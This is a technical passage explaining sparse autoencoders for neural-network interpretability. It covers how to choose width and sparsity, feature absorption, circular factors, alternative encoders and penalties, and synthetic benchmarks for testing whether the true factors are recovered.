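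Smaller SAEs miss information. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Latents whose atoms resembled none in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so they added new information. Latents with close counterparts usually made it worse, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the SAE with 768. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE's error was noticeably higher on inputs where this latent was active.

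Larger SAEs may also combine factors instead of separating them. Suppose every input shows one of three colours and one of three shapes. An SAE with six latents can represent each input with two active latents, one for the colour and one for the shape. An SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one is active per input. An L1 penalty favours the combined latents too. If the colour and shape atoms are orthogonal and of unit length, and both factors have strength 1, the two separate activations add up to 2, while a combined atom of unit length needs an activation of only about 1.41.

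To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the atoms of the SAE with 49,152 latents. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used four per atom on average. It split the atom for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, and words starting with E, among others. Given descriptions of an atom's parts, a language model picked the right atom out of five 73% of the time. Many of the parts also resembled the atoms of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents.

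The evidence for missing information is stronger than the evidence for combinations. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms. A network might also have a single factor for Einstein whose atom lies close to those for other scientists and other Germans. A meta-SAE could then decompose the atom even though it represents one factor.

### Scaling relations

Once an SAE is wide enough to capture every factor, adding latents might stop reducing its error, and the width at that point would be an estimate of m. Researchers have not seen this happen. In the GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues, the error fell from 2.72 with 768 latents to 1.14 with 98,304, and the last doubling of the width still reduced it by 6%.

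In 2024, Gao and colleagues fitted the error of TopK SAEs on GPT-4 with the formula

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k),

where n is the number of latents and an error of 1 means doing no better than always predicting the average activation. Doubling the number of latents reduces the first term by about 11% at k = 32 and 14% at k = 128. The second term does not depend on n and is about 0.20 at k = 32. It can't be a true limit, because a sufficiently wide SAE can reconstruct perfectly even with k = 1. The formula is smooth in both n and k, so it gives no sign of the true values.

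They also found that larger language models need wider SAEs to reach the same error. For SAEs trained on GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to converge grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents, so ten times as many latents needed about 4.5 times as many tokens.

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) shows how an SAE's error can fall without the SAE finding new factors. In the paper's model, if every factor is a single direction, the best use of n latents is to represent the n most common factors. The error then follows a power law if the factors' frequencies do. But if some factors are curved shapes, an SAE can keep reducing its error by covering a common shape with more latents, and the error can still follow a power law. In one simulation with a single such shape, an SAE with 100 million latents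 found only 3 million factors.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in real SAEs. When they trained SAEs on shapes whose points also varied in their distance from the origin, the error stopped falling early. If the shapes in real networks are like that, they won't use up many latents.

### Choosing k and m

Since no measurement gives the true k and m, it makes sense to choose both for a particular purpose and check how much the conclusions depend on them. A reasonable procedure is this:

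1. Subtract the average activation before training. In one of the robot models in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, a shared offset made up 88 to 95% of each activation's length, and with it no penalty weight gave an L0 near 50.
2. Choose at least three widths, each about four times the last. Finding rare factors requires a wide SAE and enough text to contain them many times.
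3. At each width, train SAEs over a broad range of L0, such as 25 to 500 for a model with about 2,000 dimensions. Within each run, start with a higher L0 and lower it gradually.
4. Plot the average overlap between atoms against L0. Rule out values below the point where it rises sharply.
5. Among the remaining values, choose the one that does best on labelled examples related to the purpose. Without labels, take a value just above the sharp rise.
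6. Compare the widths by adding latents from the wider SAE to the narrower one. Stop widening when the new latents no longer improve the results that matter for the purpose.
7. Repeat the analysis with at least one other L0 and width, and be cautious about any factor that appears at only one setting.

Step 5 may require choosing between measures. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) uses latents to correct for confounding factors in texts when estimating causal effects. Sparser codes generally made the estimates more accurate, but less sparse codes improved coverage, the share of confidence intervals that contain the true effect.

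Each sign of a wrong setting can also have another cause:

| Problem | Signs | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| L0 too low | Atoms overlap much more than at a higher L0; sparse probing gets worse | Similar atoms for related factors |
| L0 too high | Many latents are active on over 10% of inputs; sparse probing gets worse | Factors that really are active on most inputs |
| Too few latents | Adding latents changes the old atoms; a simple task needs nearly every latent | Curved shapes; a task that involves many factors |
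| Too many latents | Several latents share one topic; many latents are dead | Narrow factors that the network really uses; poor training |

Dead latents are the easiest of these signs to misread, because their share depends on the sparsity rule as well as the width. In *Med-SegLens* (2026), which applies SAEs to medical images, the share rose with width, and the researchers chose a middle width partly for that reason. In *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of about 20 on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, about 14,000 latents (22%) were alive with JumpReLU and about 59,000 (90%) with TopK.

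## When factors depend on each other or are not single directions

An SAE can have a suitable width and L0 and still learn the wrong atoms, because sparse recovery also assumes that the factors occur in varied combinations and that each lies along one line. Ordinary text violates both assumptions. A text about a dog is always about an animal, and the days of the week form a cycle that no single line can represent.

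### Absorption: when one factor implies another

Suppose that the atoms for "animal" and "dog" are orthogonal and have length one, and that every active factor has strength 1. The activation for a text about a dog is then the sum of the two atoms. An SAE with two latents could learn the true atoms, or it could replace the dog atom with a merged one that points halfway between the two:

| Atoms | Code for another animal | Code for a dog | L0 for a dog | L1 for a dog |
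|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal, dog | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Animal, merged | (1, 0) | (0, 1.41) | 1 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but the merged one gives sparser codes. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the wrong dictionary, for the same reason that it favours a combined latent for "blue square". Non-convex penalties favour merging even more. On a dog text, the merged atom lowers the penalty by 29% under L1, 41% under Lp with p = ½, and 50% under L0. The log-sum, SCAD, MCP and tanh penalties also favour merging. None of them gets steeper as strengths grow, so the penalty on the merged code's single strength of 1.41 is at most 1.41 times the penalty on a strength of 1, while the true code has two strengths of 1 and so incurs twice that penalty.

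Merging adds no reconstruction error here only because every dog is an animal. If "dog" could occur without "animal", the merged dictionary could not reconstruct it, since a nonnegative code cannot subtract the animal part.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect feature absorption. They trained SAEs with four latents and an L1 penalty on four factors with orthogonal atoms in 50 dimensions. One factor was active on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the factors were independent, the SAE learned all four correctly. When one of the rarer factors occurred only together with the common one, the SAE's learned atom for the rarer factor became the sum of both factors' atoms, and the common factor's latent stayed off whenever the rarer factor was active. The two independent factors were unaffected.

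They also proved that the L1 penalty falls steadily as the atoms merge. If the dog atom contains a share δ of the animal atom, the animal latent needs a strength of only 1 − δ to reconstruct dog texts perfectly. In their version the merged atom grows longer, so the strengths on a dog text sum to 2 − δ. With atoms of length one, the sum is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which also falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41. The number of active latents stays at two until the merging is complete, so an L0 penalty does not favor merging at the start, though its minimum is still the wrong dictionary.

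#### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real SAEs using a property with known answers, the first letter of a word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations of Gemma 2 2B and compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope. One latent seemed to represent "starts with S" and detected such words with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). But it was inactive on "short", and a latent for that specific word was active instead.

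The "short" latent's atom had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the latent activated about five times as strongly on "short" as the main latent did on other words, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off harmed the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent did. After the researchers removed the probe direction from the latent's atom, switching the latent off had no significant effect.

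Their measure, the absorption rate, generalises this case:

1. Find the latents that best predict a letter. Add another latent as long as it improves F1 by more than 0.03, so that separate latents for "L" and "l" don't count as absorption.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are off.
3. For each word, estimate how much switching off each active latent would lower the correct letter's score relative to the other letters.
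4. Count the word as absorbed if the most important latent's effect exceeds the next one's by at least 1.0 and its atom has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.
5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

Every SAE they tested showed absorption, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and smaller sets of L1 and TopK SAEs for other models. The rate rose with the number of latents and with sparsity. The measure is conservative because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed factor or where the main latent is only weakened. But its similarity threshold is a weak test. About one in nine random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would pass it, so the evidence comes mainly from the effect of switching latents off.

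First letters are also an extreme case, because a word determines its first letter. Absorption may be rarer when the relationship is looser. It is hard to notice because a latent's strongest examples all fit its label. Someone using a latent to detect deceptive behaviour could miss the kinds of deception that have their own latents.

### Why optimal dictionaries contain no nested factors

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* shows that absorption doesn't depend on a particular encoder or on poor training. The paper assumes an L1 penalty, nonnegative codes and the best possible code for every input, and derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet. One condition concerns pairs of latents, A and B, and uses B's strength divided by its average, minus 1, so that "off" becomes −1. The negative of the cosine between the two atoms must lie within the range of these rescaled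 values when A is off.

In the toy experiment, "animal" is active on 25% of inputs and "dog" on 5%. Whenever "animal" is off, "dog" is off too, so the only value "dog" takes on those inputs is −1. The condition then requires the two atoms to have a cosine of 1, which would make them identical. The true atoms are orthogonal, with a cosine of 0, so the true dictionary can't be optimal. After absorption, the dog latent can be on while the animal latent is off, so its values on those inputs range from −1 to 19. The cosine between the atoms is now 0.71, and the condition holds because −0.71 lies within that range.

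Two factors that usually occur together can still satisfy the condition if each sometimes occurs at full strength without the other, so correlation alone does not cause this problem. Mutually exclusive categories with orthogonal atoms also satisfy it. Splitting is therefore the other way to make a hierarchy stable, since it replaces "dog" with a separate latent for each breed. Absorption also makes the latents mutually exclusive, because the broad latent is active only when none of the narrower ones are.

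A related condition applies to factors that the dictionary leaves out. If a dictionary has a latent for "dog" but none for "labrador", the optimal dog atom must include part of the labrador direction, even if the two true atoms are orthogonal. This agrees with the hedging experiments on SAEs that were too narrow.

The paper tested the pairwise condition on an SAE for GPT-2 Small with about 3,700 sufficiently active latents. None of the 14 million pairs violated it on the kind of web text used for training, or on English Wikipedia. Some pairs did violate it on French and German Wikipedia and on code. For example, a latent for French loan words is rarely active on English but was active on most French text, including every time a certain grammatical latent was active.

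This test is easy to pass, because a single input with "dog" clearly active and "animal" off would satisfy the condition for orthogonal atoms. As with splitting, though, if an SAE has no nested latents, that is not evidence that the network lacks a hierarchy.

### Factors that form circles and surfaces

Days of the week cause a different problem. Suppose they are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1 centred at zero. With signed codes, two orthogonal atoms could represent every point on the circle. A nonnegative code could use four atoms, one in each direction along two axes, but most days would then need two active latents, with strengths that sum to 1.27 on average. With seven atoms, one for each day, each day needs only one active latent of strength 1. A sparsity penalty therefore favours a separate atom for each day, but the codes then no longer show the cyclic order of the days.

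If the position on the circle can vary continuously and only one latent is active per input, any finite number of atoms leaves some error. Seven evenly spaced atoms leave an average squared error of 6.4%, and 14 leave 1.7%. Each further doubling cuts the error to about a quarter, so a wider SAE can always reduce its error by adding atoms to the circle. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* reaches the same conclusion for L1 in general. With unlimited latents and perfect reconstruction, the best dictionary has an atom for every direction in which data lie, which for a circle means infinitely many atoms.

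Bhalla and colleagues replace the sum of atoms with a sum of points, one from each active shape, where a shape may be a line, a circle or a surface. They call it tiling when latents each cover part of a shape. They say an SAE captures a shape if a small, fixed group of atoms reconstructs all of it, and shatters the shape if different regions use nearly separate sets of atoms. Dilution falls between these extremes, with many overlapping atoms and no small group that reconstructs the whole shape.

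They prove that a shape spanning k dimensions can be captured if k atoms span the same space, the reconstruction is good and the dictionary's coherence is below 1/(2k − 1). For a circle, the limit is 1/3. However, the proof allows negative strengths, while a typical SAE uses only nonnegative ones. With nonnegative strengths, it takes at least three atoms in one plane to go all the way round a circle centred on zero, and at least two of these must overlap by more than 1/3. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a typical SAE in this case.

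#### Tests on synthetic shapes and on Llama

In a synthetic test, Bhalla and colleagues placed 48 shapes, such as circles, spheres and helices, in 128 dimensions, with four active at a time. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents at values of k from 3 to 25. Capture was best near k = 4. Unrelated shapes shared atoms when fewer latents were active, and the SAE diluted each shape when more were. Together the shapes need about 126 dimensions, so they all fit in the 128 available without superposition. Capture would probably be harder in a network that stores far more factors than it has dimensions.

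The researchers then trained five types of SAE on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents and 500 million tokens. They analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. To test for capture, they measured how well larger and larger groups of atoms reconstructed each shape. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of atoms exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupies, which indicates dilution. On the days circle, individual latents responded to individual days. For years, which form a helix, some latents were active for years with the same last digit, and others indicated the decade.

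Comparing SAEs supports the idea that the shapes are more real than the latents. Different SAEs had only weakly matching atoms, but their codes arranged the points within a given shape in very similar ways. This may explain some of the disagreement between SAEs with different random starts, since many different sets of latents can cover the same circle equally well.

After training, researchers can try to group the latents that represent the same shape. Atoms on the same shape need not point in similar directions, so Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by when they are active. Their statistical model estimates how strongly each pair of latents tends to be active together, or to exclude each other, after accounting for all other latents. On nine latents from three known shapes, this method clearly separated the latents by shape, while similarity between atoms did not. Applied to a whole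 SAE, it also found an unexpected group related to measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. Bhalla and colleagues consider such grouping a workaround, because many latents respond to more than one thing.

### Dependence between neighbouring inputs

Factors can also depend on each other across inputs. In an image of a lawn, a patch of grass is usually next to other patches of grass. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, point out that a standard SAE's loss is a sum over patches, so shuffling an image's patches doesn't change the loss. This amounts to assuming that the codes of neighbouring patches are statistically independent. The loss therefore doesn't penalise the SAE for using different latents for different parts of the same lawn.

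Spatial-SAE splits each patch's code into a smooth part and a local part. It predicts the smooth part from the neighbouring patches alone, and the local part from whatever the smooth part leaves unexplained. The loss penalises differences between neighbours' smooth codes and similarities between their local codes. The researcher chooses the weight of these penalties.

On synthetic images with known factors, they ran 300 matched comparisons for each of four sparsity rules. These are the shares in which the Spatial-SAE did better than a standard SAE:

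| Sparsity rule | Match with true factors (MCC) | Correct active factors (F1) | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| BatchTopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ReLU | 85.7% | 85.0% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |

Two features of the test favour the new method. The synthetic images contain both smooth regions and local details, much as the method assumes, although the researchers did not sample them from its exact model. The Spatial-SAE also uses information from neighbouring patches, which a standard SAE does not. Adding the neighbour penalties to the Spatial-SAE improved F1 by up to 6.9 percentage points, so the penalties themselves help.

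The true factors in real images are unknown, so the researchers used labelled regions. They took activations from DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, and found the best latent for each label. With TopK, this latent's F1 rose from 57.5% to 65.4% of a linear probe's, and a score for how consistently codes follow the labelled regions rose from 15.5 to 25.9. Reconstruction got worse, mostly for fine detail. Labelled regions suit a method that encourages smooth codes, so these gains may not carry over to small or scattered factors.

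### Matching pursuit for nested factors

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, designed an SAE for hierarchies in which atoms at different levels are orthogonal but atoms at the same level may overlap. For example, the atoms for "dog" and "cat" might have an inner product of 0.6, with both orthogonal to "animal". On a dog text, "animal" and "dog" have readings of 1 and "cat" has 0.6, so a one-pass encoder with a threshold of 0.5 would wrongly activate "cat".

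MP-SAE replaces the one-pass encoder with a fixed number of matching pursuit steps. It uses a simpler form of matching pursuit that doesn't recompute the strengths of atoms it has already selected. After it subtracts "dog", the reading for "cat" is zero. After each step, the remainder is orthogonal to the atom just selected, but not necessarily to earlier ones. Extra steps never increase the reconstruction error, so a user can choose the number of active latents after training.

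On synthetic trees, the MP-SAE preserved both the overlaps within levels and the separation between levels. Costa and colleagues report that the existing SAEs they tested, including one with an objective meant for hierarchies, did not preserve both. They also found features in image models that standard encoders missed, including some shared between pictures and text.

However, matching pursuit does not remove the cause of absorption. It needs two steps to decode a dog text correctly with the true atoms, but only one with the merged atom. If there are enough steps for either dictionary, the loss is zero in both cases and training does not favor the true one. If other factors compete for the same steps, the merged atom is again the better choice. The synthetic results are encouraging, but they concern overlap between atoms more than the incentive to merge them.

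### Penalties on groups of atoms

Group sparsity changes the penalty instead of the encoder. The group lasso groups several latents and penalizes the square root of the sum of their squared strengths. If two atoms with signed strengths span the plane of a circle, this penalty is 1 everywhere on the circle, the same as for a single atom pointing exactly at the right day. Tiling the circle then no longer gives a lower penalty, and the two atoms reconstruct points between days without error.

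For hierarchies, one group can contain "animal" and "dog", and another can contain only "dog". Keeping "animal" active on dog texts then adds relatively little to the penalty. The table shows the penalty for a dog text when the dog atom contains none of the animal atom, a share of 0.3, or as much animal as dog. All atoms have length one.

| Dog atom | L1 | Groups, root of summed squares | Groups, largest strength |
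|---|---|---|---|
| True | 2 | 2.41 | 2 |
| Partly merged | 1.74 | 2.30 | 2.09 |
| Fully merged | 1.41 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

The usual group penalty prevents full absorption, but a small amount of absorption still lowers the penalty. Penalising only the largest strength in each group removes that incentive. Even then, if dogs made up more than about 63% of animals, the penalty would be lower with the merged atom in the place meant for "animal".

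The main difficulty is having to choose the groups before knowing the factors. A wrong tree could impose a hierarchy that the network doesn't have. Chanin and colleagues suggest the group lasso and hierarchical sparse coding as possible remedies for absorption but did not test either.

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bart Bussmann and colleagues proposed in 2025, arrange the latents in nested sets without specifying a tree, and require each set to reconstruct the activation on its own. If "animal" is in the smallest set and "dog" is not, the animal latent has to be active on dog texts. But the smallest set is a narrow SAE, so it is prone to hedging. Matryoshka SAEs were also among the five types that diluted the shapes in Llama.

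### Exceptions, or the wrong model?

The argument that curved factors are exceptions goes back to *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, a 2024 paper that found circles for days and months in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The models used these circles to answer questions such as which day is two days after Monday. When the researchers moved an activation within the plane of the circle, the answer depended on its angle and not on its distance from the centre, so the strength of any one direction did not determine the answer. But they found no other multidimensional factors that were easy to interpret. In its summary that June, Anthropic noted that such factors might be rare, with most concepts still combinations of single directions, or that the search method might have missed them.

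Later evidence makes the second explanation more plausible. The 2024 search clustered SAE latents, and Bhalla and colleagues found that the similarity between atoms used in earlier work fails to group latents from the same shape. They argue that interpretability should treat geometric objects, rather than directions, as its basic units. However, they chose most of their examples because the underlying quantity varies continuously, and they describe about half of them as lines or one-dimensional scales. Their results show that curved factors exist and matter to the model, but not what share of the model's factors are curved.

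Costa and colleagues question the linear hypothesis for a different reason, which is that useful factors need not be readable with a linear map. Their encoder finds some factors by first subtracting others. This counts against linear read-outs but not against linear mixing, since the MP-SAE still reconstructs each activation as a sparse sum of atoms. They also cite "onion-like" representations, which linear maps can't read, in networks trained on a simple copying task. These would be a more serious exception if they were common in large language models.

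Absorption is not evidence against the linear model. In experiments by Chanin and colleagues, the data were exact sparse sums of orthogonal atoms, and the SAE still learned the wrong dictionary. The error came from using sparsity to choose between dictionaries. Curved factors do contradict the assumption that each factor is a single direction, but activations can still be sums of a few parts if a part can have more than one dimension.

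## Testing recovery on data whose true factors are known

In the absorption experiments, the researchers could tell that a dictionary was wrong only because they had made the data themselves. With synthetic activations, researchers can measure recovery directly and find which step of a method fails.

### Building and scoring a test

A basic test has three steps:

1. Choose a dictionary W with m atoms in d dimensions, usually at random.
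2. Draw a sparse code z for each sample by picking which factors are active and how strongly.
3. Compute y = Wz, perhaps add noise, and give the method only the activations.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues draw the entries of W from a normal distribution, activate up to k factors per sample at strengths between 0 and 1, and add no noise. In theory, recovery should succeed with random atoms when there are enough dimensions.

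The usual score for codes is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). One computes the correlation across samples between every true factor and every latent, then pairs factors with latents one to one so that the average correlation is as high as possible. Suppose the correlations are these:

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Factor 2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
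| Factor 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Taking the best latent for each factor would give an average of 0.70, but it would use latent 1 twice. If factor 1 is paired with latent 1, factor 2 can score at most 0.2. The best one-to-one pairing matches factor 1 with latent 2, factor 2 with latent 1 and factor 3 with latent 3, so the MCC is (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.8)/3 = 0.67.

Correlation ignores scale, so a latent that always has half the true strength still scores 1. A low MCC also doesn't show whether the error comes from the atoms or the encoder. The cosine similarity between each true atom and its matched learned atom tests the dictionary alone. One can also compare the sets of active factors, called supports. Precision is the share of active latents whose matched factors are active, and recall is the share of active factors that the method finds.

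Even a random dictionary scores above zero on cosine similarity. By a rough calculation, 100 random atoms in 47 dimensions, matched as well as possible to 100 true ones, would average about 0.35. The SAEs of Barin-Pacela and colleagues averaged between 0.33 and 0.93 depending on their type, so the worst of them may have learned nothing about the true atoms.

### From the true dictionary to a plain SAE

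Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared methods that differ in where the dictionary comes from and how they compute the codes. Their per-sample method is FISTA with an L1 penalty. For classical dictionary learning, they alternate between running FISTA and updating the dictionary atoms.

| Dictionary | Codes | Typical MCC |
|---|---|---|
| True | FISTA | 0.95 or more |
| From classical dictionary learning | FISTA | 0.75 to 0.95 |
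| From an SAE | FISTA, starting from zero | 0.15 to 0.4 |
| From an SAE | FISTA, starting from the SAE's codes | 0.15 to 0.4 |
| From an SAE | The SAE's encoder | 0.15 to 0.4 |

The result in the table's first row held for every size from 50 to 10,000 factors. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give 0.83 as the minimum in their conclusion, perhaps because they mean the harder test on unseen combinations described below. Classical dictionary learning fell below its typical range when there were many factors, and TopK SAEs sometimes did much better than the table shows.

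#### How many dimensions recovery takes

To find the point where recovery becomes possible, the researchers varied the number of dimensions for 50, 100 and 200 factors, with 3, 5 or 10 active. With the true dictionary, MCC rose sharply to nearly 1 once d exceeded about

2k ln(m/k).

The constant of 2 in earlier estimates comes from this. For 100 factors with 10 active, the formula gives 46 dimensions. Classical dictionary learning showed the same jump but needed somewhat more dimensions.

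The SAEs levelled off at an MCC between 0.2 and 0.5. According to one caption, this happened regardless of the number of dimensions, but the text describes some improvement as dimensions were added. Their scores stayed far below 1 in settings where the true dictionary gave nearly perfect codes.

#### More data and more factors

With 100 factors, 10 active and 47 dimensions, classical dictionary learning had an MCC of about 0.5 after 100 training samples and about 0.98 after 1,000. SAEs gained little from more data. ReLU and TopK SAEs stayed between 0.35 and 0.45 up to 100,000 samples, and JumpReLU SAEs fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

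With 10,000 factors, the MCC of classical dictionary learning was only about 0.3. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning large dictionaries is the main open problem. However, the runs with more factors used the same 5,000 training samples as the runs with fewer. With 10 of 10,000 factors active per sample, each factor appeared in only five samples on average. In the run with 100 factors and 100 samples, each appeared in ten on average, and the MCC was as low as 0.5. A lack of data could explain much of the decline. A fairer test would increase the number of samples along with the number of factors.

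Computation time is also an obstacle for classical dictionary learning. The method took about as long as SAE training for up to 1,000 factors, but as much as 6,000 seconds for the largest problems.

#### Why a better encoder doesn't help

The last three rows of the table use the same dictionary and have similar scores, which suggests that the SAEs' atoms rather than their encoders limit recovery. The atoms' lengths were about right, and replacing them with the true lengths changed nothing, so the error was entirely in the atoms' directions.

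Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether a poorly chosen L1 penalty had lowered FISTA's scores. With 5,000 factors, the best penalty raised the MCC on one SAE dictionary from about 0.25 to 0.4, still far below the 0.95 that FISTA reached with the true dictionary. This modest gain fits better with their statement elsewhere that replacing the encoder consistently improved on the SAE than with their summary that it made no meaningful difference.

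With 100 factors, the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs activated about 90% of their latents. The precision of their supports was about 0.1, which is what activating latents at random would have given, since 10% of the factors were active. These SAEs had trained with a sparsity weight of only 0.0001, and the check on the L1 penalty varied it in FISTA, not in SAE training. A stronger penalty during training might have led to better atoms, so the results are weak evidence about well-tuned ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs.

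TopK is a fairer test because it fixes the number of active latents. With 100 factors, its atoms had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and its MCC on unseen combinations was 0.87. This conflicts with the plateau of 0.35 to 0.45 reported for TopK with the same number of factors when the amount of data was varied, so it is unclear whether TopK fails on the small problem or nearly solves it. With 5,000 factors, only about 3% of the latents that TopK activated were correct. The cosine similarity of its learned atoms is given as 0.2 to 0.35 in the text, but as above 0.9 at every size in a caption.

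Even an imperfect SAE dictionary can speed up classical dictionary learning when used as the starting point. When the researchers started from the TopK dictionary, the MCC rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds, while a random start took about 50 rounds to reach 0.94. Both starts led to the same final MCC. The text gives these numbers for 100 factors, but the plot's caption gives 5,000. According to the text, neither start led to a good dictionary with 5,000 or more factors.

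### Combinations that never occurred in training

A network's inputs may combine factors in ways that were absent from the data used to train an SAE. To imitate this, Barin-Pacela and colleagues let factor 1 occur only with factors from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with factors from the second half in the test data. A classifier then predicts from the codes whether factor 1 has a strength above 0.5.

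A small example shows why a linear classifier on the activations can fail here. The atoms are (2, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), with strengths zᵢ between 0 and 1. The training data contain factors 1 and 2 together, and factors 2 and 3 together. A linear classifier that computes 2z₁ − z₃ and applies a threshold of 1 can be perfect on both pairs. It ignores factor 2, and subtracting factor 3 does no harm because factor 3 never occurs with factor 1.

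When factors 1 and 3 occur together, the subtraction hides factor 1. With z₃ = 1, the reading never exceeds 1, however strong factor 1 is. If strengths are uniform, the classifier is wrong on a quarter of these inputs. The activation still determines z₁, because it fits only one nonnegative code with at most two active factors. A method that infers this code can apply the threshold to z₁ alone.

In the larger experiments, FISTA with the true dictionary gave about 97% accuracy on unseen combinations. With up to 500 factors, classical dictionary learning reached 92%, compared with 83% for a linear classifier on the activations. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over the activations.

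A larger encoder, which the amortisation-gap theorem does not cover, can fit the training data better without learning to separate the factors. When the researchers added a hidden layer of 256 units to an SAE on a three-factor problem, the SAE recovered the combinations seen in training almost perfectly, but it assigned inputs with the new combination to the pairs it had already seen.

### What probing accuracy says about recovery

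For language models, Barin-Pacela and colleagues turned to probing. They trained a classifier on each method's codes for eight text-classification tasks, such as telling apart professions in short biographies. These are the average accuracies over three runs:

| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Codes from classical dictionary learning | 92.38% | 95.79% |
| SAE codes (TopK for Gemma) | 92.21% | 94.63% |
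| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |

The first column is Pythia according to the text but Gemma according to a caption. On Gemma, classical dictionary learning beat TopK on all eight tasks and raw activations on six. Barin-Pacela and colleagues write that SAE codes never did better than raw activations, but TopK scored 94.62% on a news-classification task, against 94.55% for raw activations.

These results show that per-sample inference is practical with 16,384 atoms, but they do not establish better recovery. The advantage over raw activations is 0.17 percentage points in both models. For Pythia, with 1,000 test texts per task, that is about 14 texts out of 8,000. The Pythia dictionaries were also trained on only 50,000 tokens, far fewer than is usual for SAEs. None of the tasks withheld combinations of factors, the condition that produced the largest differences in the synthetic tests.

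A classifier can also succeed with badly wrong codes. In the synthetic test with 10,000 factors, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained a linear read-out of all the factors. Its MCC was only 0.07, yet its best output separated strong from weak instances of factor 1 with an AUC of about 0.93 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Good performance on this one label was therefore almost no evidence of how well the read-out recovered the other 9,999 factors.

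*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compared sparse probing accuracy with recovery of the true atoms in 35 SAEs trained on synthetic data, covering five designs at seven values of L0. Sparse probing is a stricter test than a classifier on the whole code. Even so, probes with 16 latents detected single factors with over 99% accuracy in nearly every SAE, while the match between learned and true atoms ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The probe scores were too close to the maximum to separate good dictionaries from mediocre ones.

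Probing still ranked the SAEs reasonably well in some conditions. For single factors, the rank correlation between probing accuracy and the match with the true atoms was 0.76 with four latents. For labels that combined two or three factors, such as "A and B" or "A or B", it reached 0.87 with 16 latents. Such labels may be closer to human concepts, since "the letter L" could combine a factor for the capital with one for the lower-case letter.

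Two other common scores did worse. One measures whether switching off latents removes a spurious association that a classifier has learned. At its usual setting, it ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true atoms and strengths, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. The other measures whether switching off latents damages one classifier without damaging related ones. At its usual setting, it had almost no correlation with how well the SAEs matched the true atoms. Chanin therefore advises against using either.

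### Bounds on the error in the codes

Knowing the correct dictionary limits the error in the codes only under certain conditions. Suppose a method uses the true dictionary and returns a code with at most k active factors, as the true code has. The difference e between the two codes has at most 2k non-zero entries, so with unit-length atoms of coherence μ,

‖e‖² ≤ ‖We‖² / (1 − (2k − 1)μ),

provided that the denominator is positive. Here We is the difference between the true and the reconstructed activation. With μ = 0.1 and three active factors, the squared error in the code is at most twice the squared reconstruction error. With five active factors it can be ten times as large, and with six this bound gives no guarantee.

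*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) derives an upper bound for SAEs that also depends on coherence and sparsity. It adds a lower bound in which some of the error comes from unstable interaction between the encoder and decoder. The earlier three-atom encoder, which sets readings up to 1.8 to zero, shows this kind of instability. Given three times the second atom, it returns the code (0, 3, 2.4) instead of (0, 3, 0). Decoding that code and encoding the result gives roughly (0, 4.9, 4.8), so the false factor grows. Decoding and re-encoding the correct code for twice the third atom, (0, 0, 2), leaves it unchanged.

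*Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery* adds a training penalty for codes that are not self-consistent in this sense. The penalty reportedly improves recovery for existing SAE designs on synthetic and real data. But self-consistency alone can't identify the true atoms, because the merged "animal and dog" atom from the discussion of absorption also returns the same code after decoding and encoding.

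### Larger benchmarks

Barin-Pacela and colleagues used independent factors at the limit of what theory allows. Other benchmarks differ in both size and difficulty. The last column gives the number of dimensions divided by k ln(m/k). Recovery with a known random dictionary becomes possible when this ratio is about 2.

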